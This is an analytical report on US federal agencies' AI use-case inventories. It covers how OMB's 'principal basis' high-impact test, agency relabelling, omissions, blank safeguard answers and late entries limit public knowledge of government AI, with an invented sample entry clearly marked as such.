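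The 2024 form had also covered whether people in the agency could review information about the tool, such as its performance figures and intended use. Agencies reported complete documentation for only 17.2% of entries and none for 16.3%. An agency with no documentation for a product it bought is unlikely to know much about the model inside it, so readers could use those answers to identify agencies that would probably struggle to trace the models in their own tools.

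The shorter form did get better answers to the questions it kept. Among entries that had to state whether the agency or a contractor developed the system, blanks fell from about one in five to under 3%. A short questionnaire that agencies finish may be worth more than a long one they half complete, and 62 columns was a lot to fill in for every chatbot pilot. That supports cutting some questions, but the contract identifier is a single number that the purchasing office already has.

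### The commercial-product list

OMB has a separate list for commercial products because so much ordinary software now contains AI that OMB considers it "impracticable" to report every instance individually. Agencies can therefore report each of the twenty common tasks once, even if many offices do it. For the task of transcribing or summarising an interview, OMB does not distinguish between interviews with job applicants and interviews with people claiming benefits.

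The US International Trade Commission, which investigates trade disputes and can block imports, has no individual entries. According to USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), a review found nothing to report beyond eleven of the common tasks. The Commission names Microsoft 365 Copilot for nine of them, including summarising long reports, and estimates between 1 and 100 users for each. Those reports could be trade journals that staff read for background, or they could be evidence in a case. The list has no column for saying which, what data staff put into Copilot, or who checks the result.

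In 2024 agencies still made an entry for each of these uses and marked whether it was one of 19 common commercial tasks. Das and colleagues found that 39.0% of agencies reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports that year, against 86.7% in the 2025 list. Some of the increase must be real growth, but some is probably due to the format, since ticking a box once is much less work than writing an entry. They also found that 37 of the 45 agencies in the 2025 list named Copilot, which gives an idea of how much use the individual entries now leave out.

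The commercial-product list gives each product's name and number of users, which a full entry does not. The 36 columns of the main file include the vendor, but a reader may still not know which of the vendor's products the agency bought or how many people use it.

Agencies must report high-impact uses individually, even when the product is off-the-shelf, but this rule applies only after someone has noticed that the product is used in casework and judged that use high-impact. Read literally, the rule also lets an agency keep a use on the commercial-product list if the use is presumed high-impact but the agency has decided it is not. OMB checks submissions against its required fields, so it can find missing answers but not uses that an agency left out.

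### A sample entry

The entry below is an invented example of how the benefits office might report its summaries if it gave them a full entry. The agency, vendor and tool do not exist, and the answers are written in the style of real ones.

| Field | Invented answer | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Use case name | Claim File Summary Assistant | Which product this is |
| Agency and bureau | Department of Public Benefits, Office of Disability Claims | How many examiners use it, and on how many claims |
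| Stage | Deployed; operational since 3 March 2025 | Whether the vendor has changed the model since then |
| High-impact? | Presumed high-impact but not. "Examiners make all decisions. The summary is not a principal basis for any decision." | How much of the file examiners read for themselves |
| AI classification | Generative AI | Which model, and who developed it |
| System outputs | "A one-page summary of the claimant's file, with links to supporting documents." | How often the summary omits something important |
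| Vendor | Purchased from a vendor: Tallowfield Systems | Which contract paid for it, and which cloud host runs the model |
| Authorization to operate | Yes: Claims Management Platform | Whether the security review covered the AI |
| Training and evaluation data | "The product uses commercially available language models. The agency did not train them." | What the agency tested the summaries on, if anything |
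| Personal information | Yes | Whether the vendor, host or developer keeps any of it |
| Privacy impact assessment | Link to the assessment for the Claims Management Platform | Whether its authors knew about the summaries |
| Testing, monitoring and appeals | Blank, because OMB requires these answers only for deployed high-impact uses | Whether the agency does any of this voluntarily |

A reader of this entry learns that a language model reads disability files containing personal information, that Tallowfield sold the tool, and that the agency considered whether the tool is high-impact and decided it isn't. The reader could then write to the agency with specific questions or look for Tallowfield's contracts. A claimant whose denial left out a doctor's letter would have some reason to suspect the summary, but no proof that the examiner relied on it.

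If the examiners had instead started pasting files into the office's copy of Copilot, the agency's only public record of this could be one line on the commercial-product list. The line would have a yes for summarising long reports, Copilot as the product and an estimate of 1 to 100 users.

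## How the high-impact test decides what is disclosed

The safeguard rows in the hypothetical benefits entry were blank because the agency decided its summaries were not high-impact. Agencies make that decision themselves, and it determines most of what the public can learn about how they control an AI tool.

### From a judgement to a set of questions

OMB wants agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risks of AI, so an official close to the office that uses the tool often makes the first judgement about whether its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. OMB presumes that uses in fifteen categories are high-impact. If the official finds that a use in one of these categories is not, the chief AI officer can reverse that finding at any time and must give it to OMB on request.

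The label and the stage of the use then determine what else the agency has to put in the entry.

| Label and stage | What the agency must add |
|---|---|
| High-impact, deployed | Answers to nine questions, on testing, the impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, appeals and public feedback |
| High-impact, in development or a pilot | None of the nine answers |
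| Presumed high-impact but not | A written justification |
| Not high-impact | Nothing |

An agency decides whether a use is high-impact before it answers the questions, so readers can't use the answers to check that decision. If the benefits office wrongly decides its summaries are not high-impact, it never has to report the test results that might have exposed the mistake. But OMB separately tells agencies to publish a summary of each determination with its justification, where the law allows.

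### The dispute over "principal basis"

Critics have focused on the phrase "principal basis". Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, told FedScoop that it is "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it can be very hard to tell whether an output meets the definition, because most of these systems combine software with a person. Friedler would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer.

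Das and colleagues point out that before the Trump administration's memo, Biden's 2024 memo already defined rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI by whether its output was a principal basis for a decision. Friedler and Selbst (2025) compare the two memos in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* and find that they cover largely the same AI. They note that the Trump memo's list of presumed high-impact uses drops some, including election infrastructure and many uses in education, such as deciding who is eligible for student aid.

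A smaller change of wording probably matters more for language models. In 2024, OMB presumed that AI was rights-impacting if it controlled or significantly influenced the outcome in a listed area. The presumption now covers AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in a listed area. Read literally, this requires an official to decide whether the AI is a principal basis before the presumption applies, which makes the presumption redundant. Agencies seem to apply the presumption by topic instead, since otherwise they could not label a use "presumed high-impact but not".

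### Why general-purpose models tend to fall outside

A tool that scores people fits the test fairly easily. If an office rejects every applicant who scores below 40, the score is a principal basis for the rejection. A general-purpose model is usually used earlier, to summarise a file, translate an interview, rank the cases in a queue or draft a letter, and then an official decides. The agency can call each output one input among many. In the benefits office, the examiner also has the medical records, the claimant's statement and the regulations.

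That description treats the inputs as independent, but the summary affects which of the other documents the examiner reads. An examiner can disagree with a score that looks wrong but can't weigh a doctor's letter without knowing it is in the file. Translation has the same problem, because an officer who doesn't speak the applicant's language relies on the model to understand everything said in the interview. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses covers that kind of translation but has no similar category for summaries.

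Ranking can shape a case before any official looks at it. Das and colleagues found that agencies labelled almost half of the triage tools in the 2025 inventory as high-impact. For the rest, a person still makes the final decision, but the tool affects which cases get a quick answer and which get close scrutiny.

Agencies can also split one model's work across several entries. Suppose a model translates a claimant's letters, summarises the file, suggests a priority and drafts the denial. If the agency reports these tasks as four tools, each looks like a minor contribution, and no entry covers all four.

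OMB's description of risk is broader than its high-impact test. In the same memo, OMB says that AI can create risk even when it "merely informs" a decision, when a person oversees it, or when the people involved don't know how much it influenced them. An official could therefore agree that the summaries are risky in OMB's sense and still correctly label them not high-impact.

This argument rests on the wording of the test, so it doesn't show how often language models get the label. The label can be rare for AI of all kinds. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that only two of the Department of Health and Human Services' nearly 450 entries have it, and that the department demoted several systems it had previously judged could significantly affect the public. An agency can also describe an output as a minor input and keep the label. The Department of Homeland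 Security called one ICE risk score "one of many factors" in managing a case, yet still listed it as high-impact.

### The case for a narrow test

Friedler's question would be easier to answer, but far more tools would count as high-impact under it. The search box that finds a claimant's file is part of the decision-making process, and so is the software that transcribes a phone call. An agency with 300 such tools would have to answer 2,700 safeguard questions, nine for each tool, and agencies already leave many of the nine blank for the uses they do label high-impact. A reader looking for the few tools that can lead to someone losing a benefit would have to find them among hundreds of routine ones.

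Caution about AI also has drawbacks. Adam Starr is chief information officer of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, he argues that HR employees who try AI risk being accused of misusing it, while other people get the benefits of faster hiring, so employees hold back and applicants wait. Hiring a federal employee takes 87 days on average.

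The best argument for the narrow test is that human review can change the risk. Two benefits offices might use the same summary tool in different ways. In one, examiners read the whole file and use the summary to find the right page, so they would probably notice the doctor's letter. In the other, examiners read only the summary before signing. The tool is far more dangerous in the second office, but a test based only on the software would give both offices the same result.

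A wider definition may add fewer flagged entries than feared, though. Agencies flagged 16.5% of their entries under the wider 2024 presumption, according to Brookings, against 12.3% in 2025. This comparison is an imperfect test of Friedler's proposal because the 2024 definition also contained "principal basis". OMB could also ask agencies to state in every entry whether the output informs decisions about particular people, while still requiring testing and impact assessments only for the most serious uses.

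### Labels that changed between 2024 and 2025

The most careful evidence on how agencies apply the test comes from a November 2026 study by Das and colleagues, who tracked the same AI uses through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inventories. The 2024 file has no ID numbers, so they first linked entries within each agency whose titles matched exactly or almost exactly. They scored possible pairs among the remaining entries on similarity, giving 72% of the weight to the title, 20% to the description and 8% to the bureau, and an algorithm picked the best one-to-one pairing. One author then read the 186 proposed pairs for 2024 and 2025 that scored high enough, and accepted 170. With the automatic matches, this gave 1,332 uses that appear in both years.

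Of those, 272 were rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025, after the change of administration, agencies labelled 228 of them (84%) high-impact. They labelled 16 of the other 44 "presumed high-impact but not" and 28 "not high-impact". They gave no reason for 18 of the 28, including all of those at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The form requires a justification only for "presumed high-impact but not", so an agency could label a use "not high-impact" without explaining why.

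Uses that agencies had marked as affecting rights alone lost the label more often (24 of 102) than uses marked as affecting both rights and safety (14 of 153). A benefits summary would have been in the rights-only group. Agencies also changed the labels of uses they had marked as neither rights- nor safety-impacting the year before, moving 13 to high-impact and another 44 to "presumed high-impact but not". Those 44 changes probably help readers, since the agency has now acknowledged that the use is in a risky category and has to say why it doesn't count as high-impact.

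Brookings did a similar comparison and got smaller numbers, with 175 uses keeping the top label and 32 losing it. It matched entries only by agency and name, which gave just over 1,000 pairs, so it would have missed many of the renamed tools that Das and colleagues found by scoring and reading. About 15% of uses lost the label in the Brookings count and 16% in the Das count, which suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the matching method. Both studies would miss a tool that an agency had renamed and completely redescribed. Brookings counts 351 flagged uses in 2024, so Das and colleagues found no match for about 79 of them. Some of those had probably ended, and others may have continued under a new name with a new label.

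A tool may lose its label because the agency over-labelled it in 2024 or changed how staff use it, so a lost label isn't proof of evasion. The written reasons ought to help readers tell these cases apart.

### The reasons agencies gave

The justifications mostly don't explain why a tool was judged not to be high-impact. All 32 Justice Department entries labelled "presumed high-impact but not" use the same sentence, which repeats OMB's definition and adds that the tool doesn't meet it. (Brookings also counted 32 downgrades, but the match is a coincidence, as only nine of those were Justice Department uses.) One of the department's 32 entries is LexisNexis Accurint, a tool for searching records about people. The department described its outputs identically in 2024 and 2025 but moved it from rights-impacting to "presumed high-impact but not". In 2024 the department left the question about an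 impact assessment blank, and in 2025 it no longer had to answer.

Das and colleagues found 109 justifications across all agencies, but only 69 different texts. Some described the use. For one matching tool, DHS wrote that staff could use its results only for investigative leads and never as the determining factor in enforcement, though it didn't explain how analysts weigh a match. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) noted that travellers could decline its facial matching at airline check-in. The Energy Department wrote that it had not yet determined the impact of several tools, which is a reason to wait before choosing a label.

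Officials can also classify the same tool differently. PATTERN, which estimates how likely a federal prisoner is to reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs labelled it high-impact and the Bureau of Prisons did not, although both belong to the Justice Department. If officials disagree about a numerical score that OMB's list plainly covers, they are unlikely to classify a chatbot's summaries consistently.

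### Homeland Security's July 2026 revision

The April 2026 deadline for safeguards gave agencies a reason to review their labels. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that some of the 28 agencies it contacted had met the requirements and a handful were still working on them. According to Das and colleagues, the VA completed its answers for most uses and moved the others into categories that didn't require answers.

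DHS, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, posted its revision in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version. DHS had generally filled in the missing safeguard answers, but it had also changed several labels:

- **Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity.** CBP moved this tool from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but not". It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard answers it had already published.
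- **Consular Consolidated Database.** Immigration officers use this tool, which includes facial recognition, to detect fraud when they screen visa applications. DHS downgraded it too, explaining that it works as an advanced search and isn't a principal basis for any decision.
- **Answer Engine.** The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) raised this screening tool to high-impact, the only upgrade in the revision, and described its safeguards. It marked the appeal process "not applicable".

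Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology gave DHS credit for revisiting the inventory and called the Answer Engine entry more honest than before. But Bowman objected to the entry's answer on appeals, because an error could stop someone from travelling or lead to their detention. Bowman also complained that "the file gets thinner" as soon as DHS decides a system is less risky than it first thought.

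Changing a tool's stage can also reduce what is disclosed about it. ICE moved its licence-plate reader from deployed back to pilot and removed the safeguard answers, all of which had read "in-progress". DHS had previously reported that the tool became operational in September 2025. ICE also listed a high-impact translation service, built with Microsoft Azure and used in immigration interviews, as deployed since June 2025. The January inventory had still described it as not yet deployed, so ICE used it for about a year while the public record listed it as in development.

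TSA also deleted the entry for AskTSA, an assistant that sorted customers' questions and summarised their concerns. The agency did not explain the deletion or mark the tool as retired.

### The personnel office's reading

In August 2026 OPM tried to settle what "principal basis" means in federal hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memo from OPM's director, gives agencies OPM's view of common hiring tools, including language models that summarise or rank applicants. OPM consulted OMB on the memo, but OPM's views are not official OMB determinations, and each agency must still make its own.

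Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal". It depends on where the justification for the decision actually comes from, so an official's signature isn't enough to take a tool out of the high-impact category. For a tool that summarises applications, the official has to review the entire package, judge it against the job's requirements and justify the result from the underlying documents. The official should also be able to reach the same result from those documents alone. If officials in practice just approve what the AI produces, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

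The conditions for ranking are similar but stricter. An official must be able to trace each score to the agency's own scoring plan and the applicant's answers. If nobody can review how the AI reached a score, the use is likely to be high-impact even if a person certifies the result. Kupor also warns that if an official's recorded reason for a rejection only restates the AI's reason, the AI's output is the basis for the decision.

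These conditions are stricter than the Justice Department's sentence, and the benefits office would not meet them. Its examiner opened two of the documents the summary cited but not the rest of the file, so on Kupor's reading the summary was a principal basis for the denial and the tool is high-impact. The OPM memo covers only hiring, but it interprets the same phrase every agency has to apply.

OPM still concludes that most common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact when agencies meet the conditions. Starr's example is a tool that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé for an official who then considers the whole application. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clear instructions, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). But Anex-Ries worried that agencies could use a tool that assesses candidates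 and recommends some of them without the required safeguards, even though it will probably have a large influence on who gets the job.

The exemption is available only when the official reads the whole file, but a summary saves the most time when the official reads less of it. Highlighting might speed up a full review, but with hundreds of applications and a target of hiring within 80 days, officials would be tempted to read only the highlighted lines. Kupor asks agencies to check accuracy by sampling, which would catch some of these cases.

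The memo also includes a template for recording a determination, in which the agency promises to revisit its finding after a material change to the tool. Replacing the product's underlying model should count as a material change.

### Evidence on human review

The inventories contain little information about whether officials actually weigh the AI's output. Das and colleagues found that agencies reported established training for operators in only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses. Every Justice Department answer was "in progress", and the VA left the question blank every time. Agencies don't have to answer the training question for uses not labeled high-impact. An agency can therefore avoid the label by pointing to its human reviewers, without having to report whether it trained them.

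Descriptions of the reviewer's role can also become vaguer from one year to the next. In 2024 the VA compared a medical tool called Nediser to a junior radiologist who drafts reports for a senior colleague to check. In 2025 it wrote that the system "always requires human in the loop", without saying who does the checking or what they check.

Some officials doubt that agencies have enough people for this work. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contractors. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas would let AI agents work alone only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a strong risk-management framework. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at CBP, argued instead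 for keeping people involved.

Rojas works in IT and security, so the remark is weak evidence about examiners who decide benefit claims. Casework offices could collect better evidence. The benefits office's software may already log which documents an examiner opened before signing a denial, and a sample of those logs would show how often examiners read only the summary.

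## How complete the inventories are

A tool's absence from an inventory doesn't mean that the agency doesn't use it. Some uses fall outside the reporting rules, and agencies omit others that they should have listed. Existing entries may have blank answers or may have appeared long after staff began using the tool. These gaps have different remedies. OMB or Congress would have to change the rules to cover an excluded use, but an agency that has already tested a tool could quickly fill in a blank answer about testing.

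### The first audits

Agencies had to post their first inventories by March 2022. That autumn, a Stanford team searched for inventories from 220 agencies and sub-agencies and found that 168 had neither posted one nor appeared in their parent department's (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, 2023).

Some of the 168 may have had no AI to report, and the rules did not require an agency to say so. The researchers therefore compared the inventories with an earlier survey that did not depend on what agencies chose to disclose. That survey, done for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, had identified 49 agencies and sub-agencies that used machine learning. Of these, 23 (47%) were missing from the inventories. The true share was probably higher, because the survey was about three years old and counted only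 machine learning.

Even well-known tools were missing. The DHS inventory omitted the facial recognition that CBP uses on travellers, although CBP had a public website and six privacy impact assessments for it. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported no relevant uses in its inventory, but the survey had found at least one. After the researchers released their results in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation, so the publicity may have helped.

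In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the fiscal 2022 inventories of the 20 large civilian agencies that reported any AI. Five agencies gave comprehensive information, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out required items, such as the stage of each use, and two listed tools that they later decided weren't AI. GAO told all 15 to correct their inventories. The following year, it checked the 2023 inventories from DHS and the VA, and both still had gaps.

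GAO checked whether the entries followed the instructions for writing them, so it could not detect missing entries. Lawrence and colleagues could detect missing agencies because they had a second list. OMB has since rewritten the form and the rules, so neither result describes the 2026 inventories.

### Uses the rules leave out

The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most research are exempt, so a high-stakes use can be missing without anyone breaking a rule. The Defense Department does count its AI uses internally, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the department, gives a total of 378 as of February. NASA, a far smaller agency, reported 425. The Defense Department may count in larger units or may not know about all its uses, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which.

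Civilian agencies also withhold many of their AI uses. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps an internal inventory and publishes part of it through the Treasury. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March audit of the agency, the IRS listed 107 uses internally in 2024 and published 49. By June 2025 it had 126 known active uses and had marked 65 of them, more than half, as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research. These omissions appear to be within the rules. The IRS uses AI to help choose whom to audit, and the public list doesn't show how many of the 65 uses do that.

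The research exemption is vaguer. Basic and applied research is generally exempt unless it aims to build something for the agency's own use, and agencies have changed how they interpret that rule. According to FedScoop, the Energy Department's inventory grew in 2023 after a clarification of what counted as research, shrank the next year, and then more than quadrupled to 340 entries in 2025.

### Uses that agencies should have listed

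GAO also found IRS tools that were missing from the internal inventory. The criminal investigation unit had several contractor-supplied AI tools that gather online information to help build criminal cases. The agency had also left out the AI, including biometric technology, that the contractor ID.me uses to verify taxpayers' identities.

The IRS left AI uses out of its inventory for mostly mundane reasons. Officials told GAO that they hadn't known ID.me was using AI. Criminal investigators said OMB's 2024 rules were unclear about commercial tools, and that listing theirs might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven uses under the clearer 2025 rules. The IRS had also never reviewed its existing contracts for AI, and a procurement official said thousands of documents remained unexamined.

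The ID.me case is also relevant to general-purpose models. The IRS had bought a service that made decisions about the public, and the responsible officials didn't know it contained AI. The benefits office could easily end up in the same position if its contractor added a summary feature in a software update. The IRS has since started adding ID.me entries to its inventory, and in February 2026 it published a policy that explicitly covers contractors' AI.

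DHS appears to have omitted some AI uses it already knew about. A February 2025 audit by the department's inspector general found 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition, that DHS had initially left out of mandatory reporting, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) adds that all 66 were in the department's internal inventory and that DHS had no formal justification for keeping them out of the public one.

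The Small Business Administration (SBA) released its first inventory in March 2026, more than five years after the original executive order, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May report on small-business programmes. Officials blamed missing documentation and staff turnover, and could not say why earlier inventories had never appeared. They also told GAO that the SBA had paused all AI use in March 2025, except for seven pilots and projects at an earlier stage. The Palantir fraud pilot began during that pause and may be one of the seven, but readers can't check because it isn't in the inventory.

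### The Department of Government Efficiency

Brookings found that DOGE's AI was missing from the inventories. This is the most serious suspected omission, because DOGE's staff worked inside many agencies and had influence over contracts and jobs. OMB does not exempt DOGE's AI, so a tool that DOGE staff used to do an agency's work belonged in that agency's inventory.

Some of DOGE's tools may be listed in the inventories under an agency's name, with nothing to connect them to DOGE, so a reader can't tell from the inventories how many are missing. The inventories also don't list the models that DOGE's staff used. Staff could have run an open-weight model on a government laptop or used a commercial model through an existing cloud account, and neither would have required a new purchase that would appear in spending records.

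FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that after an 18-month audit of how DOGE handled agencies' data, GAO wasn't sure whether the public's data had been protected. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Education Department and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration gave incomplete information, and the VA and the SBA didn't engage with the audit. GAO was asking about data, not models, but an auditor who can't establish where the data went can't rule out that staff sent it to an outside model. If agencies won't answer Congress's own auditor, a journalist or a person who lost a job has little chance of getting an answer by writing to them.

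### Blank answers

For 2025, Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This figure doesn't measure how much was missing, because a use counts as incomplete if even one of its nine answers is blank. If agencies had answered each question 80% of the time and the blanks had fallen at random, only about 13% of uses would have had all nine answers (0.8 to the ninth power is 0.134).

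The VA accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses and left some questions blank for all of them, so one department's decision strongly affects the government-wide rate. Sorelle Friedler, the former White House adviser, told FedScoop that the VA's 2024 inventory had described how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses, and that the 2025 version lacked the same detail. She acknowledged that the VA might still be taking the same care without publishing it. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards, more than two months after they published their inventories, so some of the blanks were not yet overdue.

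The VA has since completed its answers for most uses. Das and colleagues found that it moved the rest into categories that don't require answers. The department still had 215 high-impact uses in June, according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026). If that count is current, the uses that moved probably kept their high-impact label and changed stage, for instance from deployed to pilot. Nobody appears to have published a count of the individual answers the VA has added.

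The VA gives some performance figures. One of its high-impact tools helps claims staff write memos about veterans' exposure to toxic substances by filling in parts with information from the veterans' records. The VA says that the tool was 98.12% accurate, helped with more than 181,000 forms and saved an estimated 54,581 hours, or about 18 minutes a form. If the accuracy figure applies to whole forms, roughly 3,400 of them contained a mistake. These figures are much more useful than a "yes" in a column about testing, because a veteran's lawyer can ask what happened to the forms with mistakes.

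Some completed answers also give little information. ICE officers use an app called Mobile Fortify, which sends photographs of faces and fingerprints to matching systems that CBP operates. EconoTimes quotes the DHS answer on monitoring the app for harm to privacy and civil rights: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." DHS gives no results from that monitoring, and ICE states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models.

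EconoTimes reports that GAO found in February 2026 that the DHS inventory contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. The two reviews disagreed because GAO checked whether the information was there, whereas Levinson-Waldman and Stafford wanted the detail that someone affected by a particular system, such as Mobile Fortify, needs to judge its risks.

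Low staffing makes blank fields more likely. The IRS suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries in early 2025 after cuts to the team that ran them. Officials told GAO that they would rather have an entry with only a name, a contact and a business unit than none. That is sensible for an office trying to keep track of its AI, but the public learns less from such entries. GAO found 62 entries with at least one quality problem. Over a quarter of the IRS's AI uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or stage.

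### Late entries

An annual inventory is always somewhat out of date. A tool that an agency deploys in February doesn't have to appear until the next inventory, perhaps eleven months later. A short-lived tool should eventually appear among the retired uses, but by then people may have missed their chance to appeal decisions it influenced.

Many delays are much longer than that. GAO found 43 IRS uses that had begun before the agency's first public inventory in August 2022 but did not reach even the internal inventory until 2023 or later. In November 2022 the IRS started work on a tool to spot possible insider threats among employees and other users of its systems, but the tool did not enter the internal inventory until June 2025, 31 months later. Officials attributed some of these delays to changing rules about which technologies counted and to the time it took to explain the rules within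 the agency.

DHS has had the same problem. The inspector general found 13 uses that it documented at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. The July 2026 revision corrected some old information, including the start date of ICE's interview translation service. FedScoop found that in January DHS had described a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. DHS gave the correct date only when it listed the tool as retired.

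Late inventory entries are a bigger problem for tracing models than for most other purposes. By the time the public learns that a tool exists, the vendor may have replaced the model behind it, and the developer may have withdrawn the old version. Anyone testing whether the original model tends to leave doctors' letters out of summaries would then be testing a different one.

### Why the totals mislead

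Brookings and FedScoop report that the inventories grew by about 70% in 2025, while Government Executive reports 105%. The lower figure uses a 2024 total of 2,133, and the higher one uses 1,757. The smaller total is probably an early count, made before some agencies had submitted or corrected their 2024 inventories. If so, late reporting for 2024 inflated the 105% figure.

NASA's 407 extra entries also distort the figure, because they came mainly from the change in how it reports research. The agency told FedScoop that its actual use of AI had not changed much. Without NASA, the total grew about 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186. Some of that growth may also come from more thorough reporting by other agencies. Brookings notes that nine agencies reported individual uses for the first time in 2025. Some of those uses probably began earlier.

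GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) followed 11 agencies and found that their reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Comparing the same agencies removes the effect of new agencies on the count, but not the effect of new reporting rules. In 2023, for instance, OMB told agencies to list every regression model, however simple, but it dropped this requirement in 2024.

The totals can also be too high. In another audit, GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses in the DHS inventory wasn't AI, and that DHS didn't check whether its entries were AI. About 9% of the 2025 entries describe retired tools. Of the entries that give a stage, nearly 60% are pilots or uses that agencies haven't deployed yet.

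The count also depends on how agencies divide their AI into entries. The IRS had one entry for a model first built for research and later used to choose audits in two other business units. GAO thought each setting should have its own entry because the risks to taxpayers might differ. The IRS disagreed because the goal was similar in each. GAO's approach would raise the agency's total by two.

The total counts a chatbot pilot and a tool that ranks prisoners equally, so it can't show that decisions are moving from people to machines on a massive scale. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) uses the 70% figure to argue that they are. Its complaint that the descriptions are typically one sentence long is better supported. The paper also counts 70 translation uses in 2025, up from 58 the year before. A count of one kind of tool is easier to interpret than the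 total, though changes in reporting can affect it too.

### Searching public documents for AI-written text

All these audits depend to some extent on what agencies disclose. A July 2026 pilot study, *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026), tried a method that doesn't. It ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 3,068 public documents from ten government sources, four American and six Chinese. Pangram splits a document into passages, classifies each one, and returns the fraction classified as AI-generated. The documents came from 2021, before chatbots were widespread, and from 2024 to April 2026.

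Scores for 2021 were near zero for every source, which suggests that the detector seldom mistakes older official prose for AI writing. By 2026 the average score was 5% for the American sources (95% confidence interval, 1% to 11%) and 7% for the Chinese ones (2% to 12%). Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal.

| American source | Documents from 2026 | Average share judged AI-written, 2026 |
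|---|---|---|
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% (4% to 17%) |
| News from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency | 13 | 8% (0% to 20%) |
| Federal Register documents that mention AI | 86 | No signal |
| News from the White House science office | 5 | No signal |

Both American sources with high scores belong to the Defense Department, which doesn't publish an inventory, so the method can provide some information where the inventories provide none. But the samples are small, and five documents from the science office can't show much either way. *Military Review* publishes essays by individual officers and researchers, some of whom may have used a personal chatbot account at home. Its score reflects the habits of people who write for the Army more than the AI that the Army has adopted.

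Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge other limits. Paraphrasing can defeat detectors, and accuracy can fall on unfamiliar kinds of text. Pangram can't reliably identify the model, or distinguish a document that AI drafted from one that it edited or summarised. Pangram's maker also helped fund the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest running the test every month on a fixed set of sources, publishing the selection rules in advance, and treating a rising score as a reason to look more closely at a source.

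For high-stakes uses, the bigger difficulty is that the relevant text is rarely public. A benefits office's AI-written summary stays in the claimant's file. If an examiner reads it and then writes the denial without AI, the denial contains no AI-written text to detect, even though the model shaped the decision. Published appeal decisions would be a better place to look for AI-written text than journals and press releases, but they still would not show who used AI to decide.

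### Estimating how many uses are missing

The overlap between two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many uses appear on neither. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. With n1 uses on the first list, n2 on the second and m on both, the estimated total is N = n1 × n2 / m.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an inventory lists 60 uses and researchers find 40 in the agency's contracts, 20 of which are also in the inventory. The inventory includes half of the uses found in the contracts, so it probably includes half of all uses. The estimated total is therefore 60 × 40 / 20 = 120. The two lists together contain 80 different uses, which leaves about 40 that are in neither.

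GAO suggested something close to the second list when it urged the IRS to search its contracts for AI. Procurement officials pointed out that contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants and may never mention AI. Lawrence and colleagues' comparison with the earlier survey was similar, but it matched agencies rather than individual uses.

The formula assumes that being on one list makes a use no more or less likely to be on the other. That is seldom true of government records. The same three numbers could come from an agency with 200 uses, as follows:

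| | True number | In the inventory | In the contract search | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools with their own contract | 100 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Casework done with a general chatbot | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All uses | 200 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

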